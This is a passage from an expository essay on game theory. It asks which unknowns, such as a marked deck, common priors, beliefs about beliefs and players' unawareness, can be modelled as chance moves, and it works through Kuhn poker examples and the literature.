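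Another reply is that some sets of beliefs do contain a grain of truth. If both players randomize evenly in matching pennies and each believes that the other does, their beliefs are correct from the start. However, this example assumes the equilibrium that learning was supposed to explain. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a much larger class of strategies, which includes everything a computer could play as well as the best replies to beliefs about the class itself. Playing these strategies requires a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary computer can always answer, although a computer can approximate it. In 2003 Foster and Young proposed that players who are only nearly rational could test a hypothesis about the opponent, discard it when it fails and pick a new one at random. Such players come close to equilibrium most of the time.

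A list of possible opponents can therefore be part of a game's state, like the undealt cards, if someone can supply the list and the opponents on it don't change their strategies in response. GTO Wizard's eight profiles are such a list. A rival who studies the same software, guesses which profile the user has chosen for them and plays differently may not match any of the eight. Adding this rival as a ninth profile would help only until the rival found out and changed strategy again.

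## Which unknowns cannot be written into the state?

Before treating any hidden fact as a chance move, including an opponent's habits, the modeller must specify the possibilities, their probabilities, what the players win or lose in each case, and who observes what. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that every player knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls common knowledge of the model an informal assumption. He also notes that the same mathematical structure can represent either a hidden chance move or ignorance of the situation, although the two interpretations differ in important ways.

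The deal in Kuhn poker meets every condition. Other unknowns that people face at a card table or in business do not.

| What the model needs | In Kuhn's deal | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| The possibilities | six deals | a house rule that a newcomer has never heard of |
| Their probabilities | 1/6 each, from a fair shuffle | a deck that may be marked |
| The payoffs | one or two chips | a negotiation in which neither side knows what an agreement is worth to the other |
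| Who observes what | each player sees one card | a facial expression that may give a hand away |
| Common knowledge | both players know the rules and watch the deal | any of these cases |

### A deck that may be marked

Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker suspects that the opponent can read marks on the backs of the cards. Harsanyi's method turns this suspicion into a chance move before the deal. With probability m the deck is marked, and only the opponent knows whether it is.

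The suspicion matters most when the first player holds the jack. Checking loses one chip. Bluffing against a cheat loses two, because the cheat sees the jack and calls. An honest opponent is equally likely to hold the queen or the king. A bluff loses two chips to the king and wins at most one from the queen, if the queen always folds. Compared with checking, a bluff therefore costs one chip against a cheat and gains at most ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ against an honest opponent. It can pay only if

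(1 − m)/2 − m > 0, that is, if m < 1/3.

When m is below 1/3, the first player can keep the equilibrium strategy found earlier, including its bluffs, and the value of the game falls from −1/18 to −1/18 − m/6. When m is above 1/3, the first player should never bluff, and the value stays at −1/9.

A marked deck is therefore easy to write into the state once somebody supplies m, but the rules of the game don't specify it. The solution also assumes that the opponent knows m. An honest opponent who knows that the first player is very suspicious can fold the queen to every bet, because the first player has stopped bluffing, but one who doesn't know of the suspicion will keep calling. The first player therefore needs a belief about the deck and another about what an honest opponent thinks the first player believes.

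### The dispute over the common prior

Harsanyi's construction also needs a common prior, a single starting distribution for all the players. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, called a game consistent if it has a common prior, and showed that the prior is then essentially unique. He extended the theory to inconsistent games, but recommended a consistent model unless there is a special reason not to use one.

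The best-known defence of the common prior is Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Aumann argued that people with different information may hold different probabilities, but that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. Tastes differ from probabilities in this respect, because one can sensibly ask an expert how likely a deck is to be marked but not what one ought to enjoy.

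Aumann also showed how little game theory can predict without the assumption. In this zero-sum game, the table gives the row player's result.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can secure 1 by choosing top, and the column player can avoid losing more than 1 by choosing left, so the value of the game is 1. Suppose they avoid these choices and have different priors about the rest. The row player thinks the two cells worth 9 will come up two thirds of the time, and the column player thinks the two cells worth −9 will. The row player therefore expects 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3 from middle, compared with 2 from top. The column player also expects to win 3. Both choose optimally given their beliefs, and both expect to win a zero-sum game. Aumann concluded that different priors hide the conflict of interest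 that game theory is meant to analyse.

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris took up Aumann's question of why economists let people have different preferences but not different prior probabilities. His main objection to the common prior assumption starts from Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. Yet apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, so Morris argued that an assumption ruling this out will miss important features of the world.

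Lederman replies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the theorem requires the two people to share a prior and to have common knowledge of which prior it is. Scientists with the same training might share a prior without this common knowledge, and could then disagree openly. The reply protects the idea that rational people share a prior, but it doesn't help someone who wants to write an unknown into a game, because the game's description requires common knowledge of the prior.

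*Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) explains that Faruk Gul distinguished two readings of the model. On the first, the players held their prior beliefs at a real earlier time, before each received private information. On the second, the players have only their present beliefs about the facts and about each other, and the prior is a by-product of the notation. Gul objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted in 2023) that a common prior has no meaning on the second reading. Poker has the earlier time, since the players sit down before anyone deals, but the marked deck doesn't, because no lottery that both players knew about ever decided whether to mark it.

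Aumann answered in 1998 that the earlier time can be hypothetical, since axioms often concern situations that never existed. Aumann also proved that players have a common prior if those with the same information always assign the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition practically states the conclusion, and gives sports betting as an example of people who have the same information but disagree. Hédoin adds that even the odds of a lottery ticket rest on a personal belief that the lottery is fair.

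Other theorists have tried to do without the earlier time. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, restated the assumption for players who have only their present beliefs. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, summarizes the result that players have a common prior exactly when they have no common knowledge of disagreement. Hanson (2006) asks instead how players got their priors. In his account, each player's prior should match what the player would conclude if they learned that nature had assigned these particular priors. A player who thinks that people inherit suspiciousness at random should therefore not trust their own suspicion of the deck more than the opponent's lack of it.

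None of this affects the card deal, because a fair shuffle gives everyone the same probabilities. In the other cases, a modeller who writes down one distribution for all the players is making the substantial claim that they all assign the same probabilities.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A player who blinks when bluffing may give the opponent something to observe besides the opponent's own card, and the player may not know whether the opponent notices. Aumann's answer is that the description of the states is then incomplete and the modeller should split them. The six deals in Kuhn poker become twelve states, six in which the opponent notices blinks and six in which the opponent doesn't. If there is doubt about whether the opponent knows that the player knows about the blinking, the modeller can split the states again. Aumann concluded that common knowledge of who can observe what is a tautology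 and not an assumption, because any doubt about it should be included in the description of the states.

Heifetz, in *How canonical is the canonical model?*, argues that treating one grouping of the states as common knowledge is a meaningful extra assumption. Even if each state is a complete list of true statements about what everyone knows, many different groupings fit the same lists.

A first-order belief is about the facts, such as whether the deck is marked. A second-order belief also covers the other player's first-order belief, and so on. Splitting states by each order of belief could go on forever, a regress that Harsanyi avoided by using types.

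Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that a type can represent any coherent hierarchy of beliefs about a set of basic unknowns. A type is a probability distribution over those unknowns and the other players' types. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels agree with each other. For example, if a player's first-order belief assigns a 20 per cent probability to a marked deck, the second-order belief must do the same. Theorists call the set of all such types the universal type space.

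Mertens and Zamir's construction is the strongest support for the claim that a modeller can write any ignorance into the state. It does not need a common prior, and it covers the marked deck, the blink and every doubt about doubts. However, it takes the set of basic unknowns as an input. The resulting space is also enormous, even with only two basic facts, and Mertens and Zamir note that most work on such games instead assumes a small, finite number of types, which somebody has to choose.

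An example from Lipman shows how high the levels of beliefs about beliefs can matter. An asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the low value has probability 2/3, and a buyer thinks it has probability 1/3, so the owner expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3. If these beliefs are common knowledge, both know that each expects to gain from a sale at 3/2. With a common prior this can't happen, because each side would treat the other's willingness to trade as evidence about the value.

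Lipman imitates the disagreement with a hidden draw. Suppose chance draws one of eight equally likely tickets, four low (L1 to L4) and four high (H1 to H4), and each side learns only which group contains the ticket:

| | Groups |
|---|---|
| Owner | L1, L2, H1 / L3, L4, H2 / H3, H4 |
| Buyer | L1, H1, H2 / L2, H3, H4 / L3, L4 |

If the ticket is L1, the owner gives the low value probability 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3, as before. Each is also certain of the other's probability. For example, the owner considers L1, L2 and H1 possible, and the buyer's probability would be 1/3 in all three cases. The imitation fails one level higher, because the owner thinks the ticket may be L2, in which case the buyer would think it may be H3, and an owner who held H3 would know that the value is high. Each doubling of the number of tickets extends the imitation by one level.

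Lipman proves that a model with a common prior can match the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs to any finite level, provided that the players agree on which states have a probability above zero. People can hardly check such beliefs beyond the first few levels, so in practice it may be impossible to tell a difference of opinion from a difference of information. A modeller can nearly always construct a common prior, but it may describe a random draw that never took place.

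### A belief that leaves a gap

Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler proved in 2006 that some models of beliefs about beliefs must be incomplete. They worked with what players consider possible, without probabilities, and defined a player's assumption as the strongest thing the player believes, from which all the player's other beliefs follow. Their paradox is this sentence:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

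If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then in her view he has assumed something true about her, so she should think his assumption is right. If she doesn't believe it is wrong, then in her view he has assumed something false about her, so she should think it is wrong. Both cases are contradictory, so Ann can't have the belief that the sentence describes.

Counting gives a simpler version of the difficulty. Suppose Ann and Bob each have two possible types. Ann could assume that Bob is type 1, that he is type 2, or only that he is one of the two. That makes three possible assumptions, but each of Ann's two types can hold only one. The gap widens with more types, since n types for Bob allow 2^n − 1 assumptions about him. Infinitely many types don't help either, because a set always has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem shows that some assumptions are still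 missing even if a model only has to include those that players can express in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some".

The Brandenburger-Keisler paradox does not contradict Mertens and Zamir, whose space contains every coherent hierarchy of probabilities over a restricted family of events. The space doesn't need a type for every set of types, and there are no more such probability distributions than there are types. A probability distribution over a continuum also generally has no strongest belief held with certainty, because one can always exclude another point of probability zero. "Bob's assumption" in the paradox therefore has no exact counterpart. Brandenburger and Keisler also found complete models for a weaker language without "not".

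Mertens and Zamir's space can represent the uncertainty about the marked deck and the blink, so the paradox doesn't prevent us from modeling it. The paradox does rule out a single model containing everything that players could say about each other's beliefs.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

All these constructions start from a list of basic unknowns. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* set out the standard theory of decisions with personal probabilities, called any such list a small world. A small world treats situations as the same if they differ only in ways the modeller has chosen to ignore. Lederman, following Savage, describes the worlds in these models as covering only what is relevant to the case at hand. Savage thought people could not come close to considering every possible plan in every possible state, even for a picnic or a game of chess.

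A small world works if the differences it ignores don't affect the decision. In the marked-deck example, the state "clean" also covers an evening when the deck is clean but a mirror hangs behind the first player's chair. The calculation for "clean" is then wrong, and no one can detect the error from within the model.

A player who has never considered that there might be a mirror in the room is unaware of it, whereas an uncertain player knows that they don't know whether there is one. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that ordinary models with a single set of states cannot represent unawareness, except in trivial cases. In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper represented it by using several sets of states, some more detailed than others. The true state belongs to a detailed set, while a player may reason entirely within a less detailed one.

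The three later applied the idea to the sale of a firm, in an example restated here with round numbers. A share is worth 100, minus 20 if there is a lawsuit and plus 20 if there is an innovation, and each event has probability ½. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit and values the share at 90, while the buyer has thought only of the innovation and values it at 110. Both are glad to trade at 100, although they don't disagree about the probability of any event that both have considered.

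The model needs four sets of states. The full set has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. The owner's set has two, with and without a lawsuit, and the buyer's has two, with and without an innovation. The last set has a single state that leaves out both possibilities, and it represents how each side pictures the other. The owner believes that the buyer has overlooked the lawsuit, and can't imagine the buyer thinking about an innovation.

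The model explains a trade that would otherwise be puzzling under a common prior, and an economist could use it to study which party gains from raising a new subject. But the economist has to know about both the lawsuit and the innovation to write the model down. The owner couldn't have built it, and no calculation with the owner's two states would have revealed the innovation.

### Enlarging the model in time

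A defender of the original reply about poker can answer that an analyst who learns what the players overlooked can always add it to the states, as Aumann suggested for doubts about what others observe. That is true, but a player may have to act before anyone does so.

Suppose a newcomer plays second in Kuhn poker, unaware of a house rule that anyone who wins with the jack collects an extra chip from the other player. The newcomer plays the usual equilibrium strategy and calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. A first player who knows the rule bluffs with every jack. Against the queen, the bluff wins two chips two thirds of the time and loses two otherwise, for an average gain of 2/3. Against the king, it always loses two. The jack therefore averages −2/3, compared with −1 without the rule. If the first player otherwise keeps to equilibrium play, and always calls with the queen so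 that the newcomer never collects the bonus by bluffing, the first player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. To prevent this, the newcomer would have to call with the queen half the time.

The newcomer learns the rule when the first player shows a jack and claims the bonus. The rule can then go into the model, so the newcomer can reply well for the rest of a long evening and loses little from the delay. But the newcomer has already folded a queen in the hand that revealed the rule. In a one-time sale, like the sale of the firm, the discovery comes too late to help.

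The newcomer could instead set aside some probability from the start for "a rule I haven't heard of". That possibility also needs payoffs. A bonus for winning with bad cards would favor calling more often, while a fine for calling and losing would favor folding more often. Without knowing which kind of rule to expect, the newcomer can't tell whether to call more or fold more. The possibility may still be a good reason to ask about the rules first or start with small stakes.

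Garrido-Merchán similarly distinguishes planning, in which the model is known and the task is to compute a solution, from learning, in which a player must discover the model through experience. Some exact methods for removing hidden information require the probabilities of every event and every observation in advance, so they work for planning but would work for learning only with further assumptions.

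Organized poker avoids most of these problems by controlling the game. Casinos publish the rules, replace the decks and employ a dealer to shuffle, so players can rely on the same possibilities and probabilities. Facial expressions are harder to control, so some players wear sunglasses.
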